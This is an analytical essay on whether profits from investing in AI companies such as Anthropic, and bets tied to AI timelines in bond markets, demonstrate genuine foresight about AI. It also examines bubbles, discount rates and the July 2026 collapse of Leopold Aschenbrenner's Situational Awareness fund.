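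Of all the large purchases, Bankman-Fried's comes closest to a forecast of what AI would be able to do. He shared the Anthropic founders' concerns about the risks of powerful AI, and he would have had little reason to worry about them unless he expected AI to become powerful. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's previous round, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who also invested in it, belonged to the same movement as Bankman-Fried, effective altruism, which treats runaway AI as one of the main dangers to humanity. Shares from that round have gained even more than FTX's, rising about 320-fold in price after adjusting for a ten-for-one split implied by later share counts.

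This is evidence that people in that circle foresaw something important before most investors did. It is weaker evidence of any one member's foresight, because the members shared the belief and knew each other. Mutual acquaintances introduced Bankman-Fried to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, soon after Amodei left OpenAI.

Bankman-Fried is also a poor example of a careful investor. He illegally used customers' money to make many bets, so one big success is less surprising than it would be for someone with a single stake. Judging him by his Anthropic stake alone leaves out his other investments and the $8 billion missing from his customers' accounts.

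The buyers in 2024 included the trading firm Jane Street, an investment vehicle linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund, and the Ford Foundation, a charity. They did better than almost any later investor. They had to notice that a large block of shares was for sale, have the cash, and think Anthropic was worth more than its latest price, but they did not need a view on when superintelligence would arrive. Jane Street bought more in March 2025, in a round that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion (Anthropic, 2025). Buying again at a much higher price was a separate decision and a stronger sign of conviction than the first purchase.

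### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google have gained the most in dollars. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, puts their combined paper gain at roughly $260 billion, more than three times what the IPO raised.

Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with computing. Anthropic had about 160 employees when Amazon first agreed to invest in 2023. In return for the investment, Anthropic made Amazon's cloud service the main provider for its most important work and offered Claude to that service's customers, according to 财联社's *Anthropic创纪录IPO* (2026). Anthropic has since committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing.

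The purchase therefore reflected a forecast that businesses would want to rent AI models and the machines to run them. Amazon could have profited from that forecast even if Anthropic's shares had done badly, because Anthropic would pay some of the invested money back to Amazon for computing. Amazon also took less risk than an ordinary shareholder. It invested its $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company fails, lenders have a claim on what is left before shareholders do.

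Google and Amazon also did not have to predict which laboratory would win. Each owns part of Anthropic and has its own models that compete with Claude (Gemini at Google and Nova at Amazon), so each company does reasonably well whether Anthropic's models or its own come out ahead.

Amazon and Google also helped their investment succeed. The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft rose from 11% in 2023 to about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, as Lichtenberg reports. An investor who supplies a company's computers and brings in customers has some control over the outcome, so the return reflects more than skill at predicting it. Such an investor also gets better information. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its public share sale that the cloud providers can see its pricing and commercial terms and may gain insight into its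 operations. Amazon probably knew more than outside investors about how quickly Anthropic's customers were growing, which would improve its forecasts about Anthropic but not about companies it doesn't supply.

Anthropic's staff also gained, though most never invested in the usual sense. They held about 1.8 billion share options at an average price of $2.91, and Cameron cites estimates that nearly all of the roughly 5,300 employees became millionaires on paper. Someone who joined in 2022 got options on the same terms whether they came because they expected AI to change the world or because they liked the salary.

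### Prices that others refused

The best argument for crediting the early investors is that they paid prices other professionals turned down. Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic* summarises an interview with the investor Anj Midha, under a title stating that 21 of 22 venture firms rejected the company. Midha says that almost no venture firm joined its first funding round, and that those who missed it relied on their junior staff's maps of the market instead of reasoning from first principles.

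The number of investors who turned down Anthropic is less informative than it sounds. The average firm in the survey by Gompers and colleagues turned down 98% of the companies it considered. Anthropic's rejection rate was slightly lower, at about 95%. Many investors say no to a typical start-up, and journalists ask about them only when the company succeeds.

Share prices are better evidence. Anthropic raised money again in spring 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI fashionable. The Information reported that March that Spark Capital was leading a $300 million investment, which valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion before the new money. Notice lists the price of these shares as $11.23, the same price FTX paid in 2021. At $83 a share, and adjusting for the split, the 2023 buyers held shares worth 74 times what they had paid.

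For a while after ChatGPT appeared, investors could buy into Anthropic at its pre-ChatGPT price, and most didn't. Start-up valuations had fallen in 2022, which may partly explain why the price hadn't risen. But those who bought had the same public information as those who declined and reached a better conclusion. This counts in their favour for the same reason that Aschenbrenner's buying during the DeepSeek scare counts in his.

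However, a profitable purchase shows only that the buyer thought success was likely enough to justify buying. Suppose Anthropic could only multiply in value 74 times or become worthless. A buyer in 2023 would have broken even on average if the chance of success was 1.4%. Someone who wanted to triple his money on average would have needed a chance of about 4%. A person who gave Anthropic a 5% chance and one who gave it a 60% chance would therefore both have bought, and both would have made the same return per dollar. An outsider could tell their forecasts apart only by how much each invested.

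What investors wrote at the time can help show what they expected. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* that Bessemer Venture Partners held about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offering price. According to the same report, Bessemer's investors had warned in an April 2024 memo that they could lose some or all of their money if the company missed its targets. The memo shows that Bessemer saw the investment as a risky bet on those targets, though not that it lacked conviction, since such warnings are routine in investment memos.

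The fund manager Baillie Gifford published its reasons for investing a year before the listing. Its *Anthropic* (2025) points to how quickly software developers had taken up Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and to its suitability for business customers. Quarterly revenue then grew about twelvefold. Baillie Gifford published its revenue forecast before the result, and the forecast came true. But the product was already growing fast, so its growth was easier to forecast than it would have been in 2021.

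Explanations that investors publish afterwards are weaker evidence. Salesforce Ventures' *Behind the Investment* (2026) says that when the firm first invested in Anthropic in early 2023, it had set out to find the best team bringing AI models to businesses. That may well be accurate, and the firm took part in every later round up to February 2026. But it wrote this account three years later, when Anthropic was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and an investor in a company that failed would have little reason to write one.

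### Character.AI

An investor can also profit from an AI company that fails. Character.AI let people chat with invented characters, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024, Google hired its founders and licensed its technology in a deal that press reports put at about $2.7 billion. According to those reports, the money bought out the company's investors at roughly two and a half times the 2023 price. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026.

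A venture fund's accounts would show this as a success. Anyone who backed the company because he expected AI companions to become a great business was wrong, at least about this one, but made a good profit. A sceptic who declined in 2023 because he doubted the business made nothing, although he turned out to be right. The investors profited because Google wanted the founders and their technology so much. Some of them may have foreseen this, since one founder, Noam Shazeer, was among the best-known researchers in the field. That would have been good judgement about a person and what a large company would pay for him, which is the kind of judgement many venture capitalists say they are trying to make.

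### Gains on paper

Most of the Anthropic fortunes are unrealised. Each of the seven founders sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing, about 1.4% of their holding, for roughly $280 million. Each kept about 240 million shares, whose value changes every day.

Anthropic opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed the next day at $88.91, after a week in which the Nasdaq fell 10%. Menlo Ventures' stake would have been worth about $34 billion at the opening price and was worth about $27 billion at the next day's close, though Menlo's knowledge of AI hadn't changed.

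Early holders usually agree to a lock-up, which bars them from selling for some months after a company lists so that a flood of sales doesn't sink the price. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warns that the billions of shares insiders still have locked up could push the price down over the next year. The public offering covered about 1.1 billion shares, or roughly 8.5% of the total. The market price is what buyers will pay for the small part that is for sale, so multiplying it by all the shares assumes that the rest would fetch the same.

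Even Anthropic's total value is uncertain. At the offering price, it was about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion including options and convertible notes that could become shares. Newspapers used both figures in the same week.

The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, fell sharply in the six months after it listed, which hurt employees who had kept theirs. A ranking of investors made on the day Cerebras listed would have flattered everyone who held its shares.

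Investors can also choose to hold. The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go* reported that at least four venture firms were in line to make ten times their money or more, and that backers were in no hurry to sell. GIC, Singapore's state investment fund, also said it would stay invested, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). An investor who holds is making a new forecast that the price will rise, or at least keep up with the alternatives, and the gains so far don't show whether that forecast is right.

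A company's value is even harder to establish before it goes public. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) estimated that the reported valuations of 135 American private companies, each above $1 billion, were on average 48% too high. The usual method multiplies the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, but the newest shares often have protections that older ones lack, such as the right to be paid first if the company is sold cheaply.

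Suppose a company with 90 old shares sells ten new ones for $10 each and promises to repay their buyers before anyone else. Newspapers will value the company at $1,000, or $10 for each of its 100 shares. If an old share, without that promise, is worth only $7, the company is worth $730, and the reported figure is 37% too high. An investor who bought old shares for $1 each will seem to have made ten times his money, but his shares are worth only seven times what he paid.

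Protected shares normally become ordinary ones when a company lists, so a market price replaces this estimate. Anthropic's market price was far above its $380 billion valuation of February 2026, so the early investors' reported gains had been too low. But the same investors hold many unlisted companies, which are more likely to have the problem that Gornall and Strebulaev found.

Clients act on paper gains long before anyone can check them. Menlo raised $3 billion in June 2026, the most in its 50-year history, because of an Anthropic stake then worth about $14 billion. Its clients decided to invest five months before Anthropic's shares had a public price. Dina (2026), in *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund*, says that a single bet in effect secured the new money, and asks whether Menlo can repeat it.

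## How does being right about AI differ from being right about prices?

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in spring 2023 had made 74 times their money by the listing because almost everybody else had expected far less of the company. If the 2023 price had already reflected expectations of $17 billion in quarterly revenue, the same forecast would have earned them an ordinary return. Every share price contains a market-implied forecast, the expectation that would justify paying that price. Investors earn an excess return from foresight only to the extent that their own forecast is more accurate.

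Suppose a share will be worth 100 if AI transforms the economy and 10 if it doesn't. If investors as a group see a 30% chance of transformation, then, leaving interest and risk aside, the share costs

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37

Someone who also estimates 30%, and is right, expects no excess return, however carefully he worked out the figure. He will eventually gain 170% or lose 73%, and neither result will show that his forecast was good.

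Another investor thinks the chance is 60%, which makes the share worth 64 to him, so he buys it. A year later, other investors have raised their estimate to 50% and the price has risen to 55. He is up 49%, although no one yet knows how AI will turn out. If he sells, he keeps the gain even if AI later disappoints. His return depends on how far other people's opinions moved while he held the share.

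Outsiders can run the calculation backwards to find the market-implied forecast:

implied chance = (price − value if AI fails) ÷ (value if AI succeeds − value if AI fails)

To infer the chance of success from a share's price, investors need to know what the share would be worth after success and after failure. Suppose a share costs 37 and would be worth 10 after failure. If it would be worth 100 after success, the price implies a 30% chance of success. If it would be worth 200, the price implies a 14% chance. An investor who says the market underrated AI may mean that success was more likely than others thought, or that it would pay more, and a rising price can't show which of these he got right.

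### The same forecast at a different price

Investors also pay less for money they have to wait for. The discount rate is the yearly return they require for waiting and taking risk. A payoff of 100 due in ten years is worth 46 today at a discount rate of 8%, and 32 at 12%. If investors become nervous and raise the rate they require from 8% to 12%, the price falls by 30% even though their forecast of the payoff hasn't changed.

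A rise in the discount rate can also offset much of the gain from a correct AI timeline. If investors learn that a payoff of 100 will arrive in five years instead of ten, its price at an 8% discount rate rises from 46 to 68, a gain of 47%. If the discount rate also rises to 12%, the price reaches only 57, a gain of about 22%.

OpenAI and Anthropic show how much this matters in practice. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, took the valuations from their spring funding rounds, $852 billion and $965 billion, and worked out how much revenue each company would need in its tenth year to justify them. The answer depends on the discount rate and on the cash margin, which is the share of revenue left after costs, taxes and investment:

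| Discount rate | Cash margin by year ten | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's revenue | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| 15% | 40% | $0.80 trillion | $0.88 trillion | $1.68 trillion |
| 10% | 25% | $0.57 trillion | $0.64 trillion | $1.21 trillion |
| 10% | 40% | $0.35 trillion | $0.39 trillion | $0.73 trillion |

The same two prices therefore imply combined revenue of anywhere from $0.7 trillion to $2.8 trillion a year. In the strictest case, about three quarters of the value comes from cash the companies would earn after the tenth year, so the figures depend even more on guesses about the distant future.

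Suppose the two companies' combined revenue reaches $1.5 trillion in 2036. An investor who forecast that figure in 2026 would have been right about something very hard to predict, but could not have known from the forecast alone whether to buy. The spring prices were low for an investor satisfied with a 10% return, but too high for one who required 15% and expected a 25% margin.

### Why prices can fall while a technology succeeds

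Share prices of companies with a new technology have often soared and then collapsed, even when the technology went on to change the economy. After the internet boom ended in 2000, economists looked for explanations other than collective madness. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2007), published in a leading journal in 2009, offered a well-known one. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a conference on it in October 2025, according to *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

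In their model, nobody knows at first how productive a new technology is, and people learn about it before deciding whether to adopt it on a large scale. Early on, the technology is a small part of the economy, so few people lose much if it fails, and an investor can diversify away most of the risk by holding many other shares. As large-scale adoption becomes likely, the performance of the whole economy comes to depend on the technology. Investors can no longer diversify that risk away, so they require a higher return for bearing it.

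Suppose a technology will pay 100 in ten years if it succeeds. Early on, investors see a 30% chance of success and use a discount rate of 8%, so the price is 14. Soon afterwards, the chance rises to 60% and the rate only to 9%, so the price rises to 25. Then the chance reaches 90%, but investors now require a 16% return, and the price falls to 20. Someone who bought at 25 because he was confident of success lost about 19%, even though he was right.

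Pástor and Veronesi describe the resulting bubbles as "observable ex post but unpredictable ex ante". If that is true of AI, an investor who sold at the top was lucky, because nobody could have predicted the top. Their model shows that rational investors could produce a boom and a crash, but irrational investors can produce the same pattern, so the model doesn't show which kind produced any particular one.

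AI may also raise the discount rate on shares by making growth more uncertain. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, asked what five American technology giants must expect for their spending on data centres and other equipment to pay off. That spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. In their model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year but is highly uncertain. This uncertainty raises the extra return that investors require for holding shares by about three percentage points, and interest rates rise by about half a point. Raising the discount rate by that much, from 8% to 11.5%, would cut the value of a payoff due in ten years by 27%. AI profits would have to be correspondingly larger than investors had expected just to keep the share price the same.

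Prices can also be high for reasons other than high expected profits. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a Federal Reserve economist considers an AI breakthrough that raises total consumption by half but halves the ordinary household's share, so the household ends up consuming 25% less. AI companies' dividends jump at that moment, which makes their shares a kind of insurance. If the chance of such a breakthrough is 1% a year, AI shares cost roughly twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares. Someone who took these prices as a plain forecast of AI profits would conclude that investors were much more confident than they were. (AI agents wrote everything but the preface, in which Chen warns that one proposition, about blocking AI development, is incorrect as written. The result on prices is a separate one.)

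### Interest rates as a forecast of AI timelines

Because so many things affect share prices, some economists prefer to infer AI timelines from interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, considered AI that either pushes world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Expecting either outcome should raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later or to die soon, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

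The usual textbook formula adds up the reasons not to save:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + A × expected growth

where A measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its appeal as people get richer. Even if A is only 1, people who were sure of 30% growth would require a real interest rate above 30%.

Chow and colleagues explain that share prices are a worse signal, because faster growth might raise them while the risk of extinction lowers them. Even the effect of growth alone is unclear, since it also brings higher interest rates, which reduce the present value of the larger profits.

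Their evidence linking rates to growth comes partly from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates came before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link using surveys of inflation expectations from 89 countries. None of these economies has come near 30% growth, so applying the link to AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

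In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that markets were "decisively rejecting" the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. Real rates were low, so either investors expected long timelines or they were wrong. If they were wrong, anyone sure of a short timeline could profit by betting that interest rates would rise.

Bond prices can't rule out a moderate chance of transformative AI. If investors think there is a 20% chance that they will be dead or too rich to care by the time a bond repays them, they will pay 20% less for it. For a ten-year bond, this adds about 2.2 percentage points to the yield, the yearly return from buying the bond at today's price and holding it until it is repaid. For a thirty-year bond, it adds only about 0.7 points, which would be easy to mistake for the effect of government borrowing or central bank policy.

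When the Mercatus Center recorded its interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that March, the thirty-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. Halperin took this as a sign that investors did not share the confidence in San Francisco that explosive growth would come soon, but he thought growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect in interest rates.

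Two months later, thirty-year Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2007. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributes this partly to borrowing by technology companies, which had raised $250 billion that year to build AI infrastructure, and partly to inflation fears and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve. Anyone who had bet on higher rates was in profit, before costs, whether they had made the bet because of AI or because of inflation.

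### What bond yields did when new models came out

If investors raise their forecasts of AI-driven growth when a better model appears, interest rates should rise around the release. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found the opposite. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a thirty-year bond by about 3% if the bond makes its only payment at maturity.

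To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the same number in each year. For bonds of five years and longer, random dates produced results this extreme about 1% of the time or less, over a window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after. The figure is 4% after adjusting for the number of bonds they tested. With a window of 30 days on each side, it is 13%, which most researchers would treat as inconclusive. A second method, which shifts the yield data in time instead of drawing random dates, gave 8% for the shorter window.

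The pattern is clearer when Andrews and Farboodi separate good news about AI from bad. They checked whether the median forecast date for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts, moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier for 17 releases, and yields fell significantly around those. They found no significant change in yields around the other 13. Yields still fell when they left out any one, two or three of the 17 releases, though for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant.

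The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares did not move clearly in either direction, so an investor who knew beforehand which releases would impress forecasters could not have reliably profited from Nvidia in these windows. The investor could have profited from government bonds, but only by betting that yields would fall, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory suggests.

The simplest reading is that investors became more pessimistic about growth. Using a standard model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or 1.5 points over all 30. The American economy usually grows by 2% or 3% a year, so investors would have come to expect at least half of that growth to disappear while they were paying record prices for AI shares. In the model, investors could instead have lowered their estimate of the yearly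 chance of extinction or limitless abundance by almost three percentage points in total. Andrews and Farboodi find both figures surprisingly large and discuss other explanations.

Safe interest rates could fall even if AI speeds up growth, because the people who buy safe bonds may expect to lose from it. In economist Caleb Maresca's model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year and safe rates still fall to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while everyone else expects to earn less from their labour and saves more, which pushes rates down. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Farboodi mentions a similar story about workers losing their jobs, but says she and Andrews have no specific evidence for it.

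Ricardo Caballero, another economist whose work Andrews and Farboodi discuss, argues instead that the extra saving comes from wealthy households. They receive most of the gains from AI and save a large part of them, which lowers interest rates. In his account, people in general could still expect to consume more in future.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron read the falling yields as optimism about growth. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, in The Two Cents, they argue that faster growth makes American government debt safer because taxes rise with incomes but most government spending doesn't. Using official budget estimates, they note that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points slower for ten years, the government would collect $572 billion less and spend only $43 billion less on mandatory programmes such as pensions and health care. They calculate that an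 extra 0.1 points of growth would make the existing debt worth $1.3 trillion more, and that yields would fall by about 0.7 points if investors fully took this into account.

This reading requires much smaller changes in belief. Kung and colleagues used an earlier version of the bond study, which covered 17 releases. The ten-year yield fell by an average of 0.09 percentage points over the 15 days around each release. If those falls lasted and added up, they would total about 1.5 points, which the economists' figures equate to roughly 0.2 points of extra productivity growth a year. That is well within what many forecasters expect from AI.

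The fiscal reading has its own difficulties. The economists themselves say Congress could give away the extra revenue in tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s. Andrews and Farboodi also found that the cost of insuring against an American government default hardly moved around the releases. This isn't decisive, because a government can reduce its debts through inflation without defaulting, but yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that their data can't settle which explanation is right.

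It is also unclear how much AI news moved yields. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the test to 47 models, including 23 open ones, which anyone could download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models and rose by about 0.1 points around releases of open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later.

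Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, used narrower windows of three days. They studied the natural rate of interest, which is the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Their four estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the windows around AI releases, while the natural rate rose by about one point over the whole period. AI news therefore doesn't explain why interest rates have gone up since 2020. Investors may also have learned about AI between releases, from company results or from using the models, which a study of release dates would miss.

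### Who keeps the profit

Björkegren thinks yields may have responded differently to open and closed models because investors expect different people to gain from each. Investors in AI shares also have to judge who will gain from AI, as earlier shareholders did with railways and airlines.

Peterson assumes that people and businesses will spend $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036. In that case, to justify their spring 2026 valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need to collect 56% of that spending under the strictest assumptions in the table above, and 15% under the most generous. If the total were only $2 trillion, they would need 140% of it under the strictest assumptions.

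Other companies have strong claims on the same money. In 2025, cloud companies charged fees of about 16% on Anthropic's sales through their marketplaces. Anthropic has also taken on at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about ten years, according to a report that Peterson cites. It must pay about 80% of this regardless of demand, so its shareholders will bear the loss if demand disappoints.

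Customers can keep the gains too. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran in its automated laboratory, and the two companies reported a 40% cut in the cost of producing a protein. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work. Neither company has published terms showing whether OpenAI gets a share of the revenue. An investor who predicted that AI would make laboratory research cheaper was right in this case, but OpenAI's shareholders may have earned nothing from it beyond fees for using the model.

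Competition adds to the pressure on prices. Björkegren cites two studies which found that open models cost 70% to 90% less to use than equally capable closed ones. On a platform run by the cloud company Vercel, the amount of text processed by OpenAI's models nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of that usage at published prices grew by only about 15%, because customers can do more with cheaper models. Someone who forecast OpenAI's sales there from usage alone would have badly overestimated them.

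Open models might not destroy the profits of the leading laboratories. Running a model still takes expensive computers and expertise, and Peterson points out that the firms which give their models away may stop once they catch up. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year while cheaper open models were available, which suggests many customers will pay for better models. The chipmakers have done best so far. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $81.6 billion by spring 2026, more than 90% of it from data centres.

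### Are AI shares in a bubble?

A share is in a bubble if investors pay more than the company's future profits justify because they expect to resell it for even more. Research from 2026 gives a mixed answer for AI. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, concluded in May that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They thought the big infrastructure companies had enough revenue to support much of their value. They saw more danger in privately held laboratories, software companies with thin profits, and speculative data centres. They based this judgement on a review of other people's evidence, and the results of the statistical tests they propose could still be disputed.

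Nobody can measure a bubble without first deciding what a share ought to be worth. If the price is higher than that estimate, either the price or the estimate is wrong. For example, the same valuations in Peterson's table look demanding at a discount rate of 15% and fairly modest at 10%, and he leaves open whether they reflect good prospects or "irrational exuberance". Wachter and Wachter assume that the technology giants' spending will at least break even, so their model can show how much growth the companies need, but not whether they are mistaken to expect it. In Caballero's account, high share prices partly sustain themselves, because the savings of those who profit from AI keep interest rates low, and low rates support high prices.

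Even a correct diagnosis of a bubble would be hard to profit from. Wang and Chen cite a 2019 study by Greenwood and colleagues, which found that a steep rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lead to lower returns on average. An investor who sells shares in every booming industry will avoid some crashes but miss some further gains.

### Profiting from other investors' beliefs

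An investor can also make money from a bubble he recognises. Suppose a share costs 100, of which 40 reflects its likely profits and 60 is a bubble. Investors require a return of 8% a year, and each year there is a 20% chance that the bubble will burst and its whole value will be lost. To make up for this risk, the bubble part has to grow by 35% a year for as long as it lasts, because 1.08 ÷ 0.8 = 1.35. In 1982, Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson described bubbles of this kind, in which buyers can be rational.

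The bubble has a 51% chance of surviving three years, in which case the price will be about 198. An investor who knows the share is worth only 40 has about an even chance of nearly doubling his money, and his record will look exactly like that of someone who believes the share is cheap. Unless he is better than others at judging when to sell, his average return is only 8% a year, because he loses heavily whenever the bubble bursts.

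Some hedge funds seem to have been good at predicting prices during the internet boom. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found that the funds had put a larger share of their money into highly priced technology shares than the market as a whole had. The funds caught much of the rise, then cut their holdings in many individual companies before those companies' shares collapsed. Their technology shares also did better than similar shares elsewhere in the market. This is evidence that the funds foresaw when other investors would change their minds, which they could have done without any view on whether the internet would transform the economy.

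During the technology boom of the late 1990s, a fund could fail by refusing to buy overpriced shares. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management, one of the largest hedge funds of the 1990s, correctly judged that technology shares were far too expensive and avoided them. Its results lagged, clients withdrew their money, and in March 2000, the month technology shares peaked, Robertson announced that he was closing the fund. George Soros's Quantum Fund bought technology shares in 1999 and did well that year, but lost heavily when they fell the next spring.

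Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) why an investor who is right about a price may still lose money. Professional investors mostly use other people's money, and their clients can't see whether a losing trade is a mistake or a good idea that needs more time. So clients judge by recent results and leave after losses. A wrong price often gets worse before it corrects, so the manager loses his clients just when his trade is most attractive. He then has to sell, which pushes the price further in the wrong direction.

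People who bet against a bubble are the most exposed. In the example above, someone who sells $100 of the share short because it is worth only $40 has a 51% chance of being down about $98 after three years, if his clients and lenders let him hold the position that long.

It can happen to optimists too, as it did in July 2026, when Situational Awareness had to sell most of its listed shares. In the earlier example of a share that costs 37, two investors might both correctly expect the price to reach 55. One buys with his own money. The other runs a fund that borrows a dollar for each dollar of its clients' money. The price first drops to 28, so the fund loses 49%, and its clients and lenders make it sell. The price then rises to 55. The first investor has gained 49% and the fund has lost 49%, though both made the same correct forecast.

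## What did the rise and fall of the fund Situational Awareness show?

In July 2026, Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, had to sell at a bad time because it had borrowed money. When prices fell, its lenders demanded money, and it sold most of its listed shares at a discount. According to The Decoder, some of those shares recovered soon afterwards.

Aschenbrenner published dated predictions about AI in June 2024 and opened a fund the next month to bet on them. His case is a useful test of whether returns show forecasting skill because readers can grade the predictions without knowing what the fund earned.

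### What clients earned

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* that the fund had about $225 million in initial backing from investors such as Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. The Wall Street Journal reported a gain of 47% after fees for the first half of 2025, when the S&P 500 gained about 6%. Prajan lists gains of 67%, 33% and 56% for the last three quarters of that year. If both sources are right, the fund lost about 12% in the first quarter of 2025, when DeepSeek's model sent AI shares down.

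According to The Free Press, the Journal reported in June 2026 that the fund had gained 270% in the first five months of the year and more than 1,000% since it opened. These figures are consistent, since $100 invested at the start of 2025 would have grown to about $305 by the end of that year and $1,130 by the end of May 2026. The gain for 2026 reached 439% by the end of June, so the fund must have gained about 46% in June.

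The fund lost 67% in July and gained about 6% over August and September. That left it down 65% for the quarter but still up 88.5% for the year through September.

A client's result depended almost entirely on when he joined:

| Date of investing $100 | Value at the end of June 2026 | Value at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | over $1,600 | over $560 |
| 1 July 2025 | $1,118 | $391 |
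| 1 January 2026 | $539 | $189 |
| 1 June 2026 | $146 | $51 |
| 1 July 2026 | $100 | $35 |

All five clients backed the same manager, who had the same view of AI throughout. After the crash, the client who joined in 2024 had more than five times what he had invested, while the one who joined in June 2026 needed the fund to almost double to break even. If a client's return measured Aschenbrenner's foresight, these two clients would have to reach opposite conclusions about him.

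The fund's published return also weights every month equally, however much money clients had invested. The original $225 million would have grown to about $3.6 billion by the end of June 2026, so most of the money at the peak came from later investments and the gains on them. If clients had $1 billion in the fund at the start of 2026 and added $5 billion on 1 July, the first $1 billion would have gained $885 million by the end of September, and the added $5 billion would have lost $3.25 billion. The fund would still report a gain of 88.5% for those nine months, although its clients had lost about $2.4 billion overall.

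Nobody outside the fund knows its true size or how much it lost. Son reported a peak of $45 billion in July and about $10 billion after the crash, which probably explains the widely quoted loss of $35 billion. But a 67% loss that leaves $10 billion implies a starting point of about $30 billion and a loss of about $20 billion. The $45 billion figure may include borrowed money. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* says only that the fund had managed more than $20 billion before the crisis.

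### How the July crash happened

The fund had bought shares in companies that supply physical infrastructure for AI, such as the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, the data-centre operators CoreWeave and Nebius, and Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. It had also shorted software companies, including Adobe, Salesforce and Intuit, because Aschenbrenner expected AI to replace much of what they sell. 晓静 reports that it also shorted Micron, an American memory-chip maker.

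Short positions usually protect a fund when the market falls, since it can buy the shares back for less. They failed here because the software shorts depended on the same belief as the purchases, that AI spending would pay off. Investors who began to doubt this sold chipmakers and bought software shares. The Free Press reports that most of the fund's AI shares fell more than 30% in the second half of July, while the software companies it had shorted rose by a similar amount. If a fund holds $2 of shares and has shorted $1 of shares for each dollar of its own money, it loses 90% of that money when both positions move 30% against it.

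Other funds had similar positions. A popular strategy called momentum involves buying shares that have recently done well and shorting those that have done badly. By mid-2026, that meant buying AI suppliers and shorting software. When many funds abandon such a trade together, the winners fall and the losers rise. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026) reports that a Morgan Stanley index of this strategy fell 17.4% in four trading days, its worst four-day fall on record. The S&P 500 stayed near its high throughout, so a bet against the whole market wouldn't have helped Situational Awareness much.

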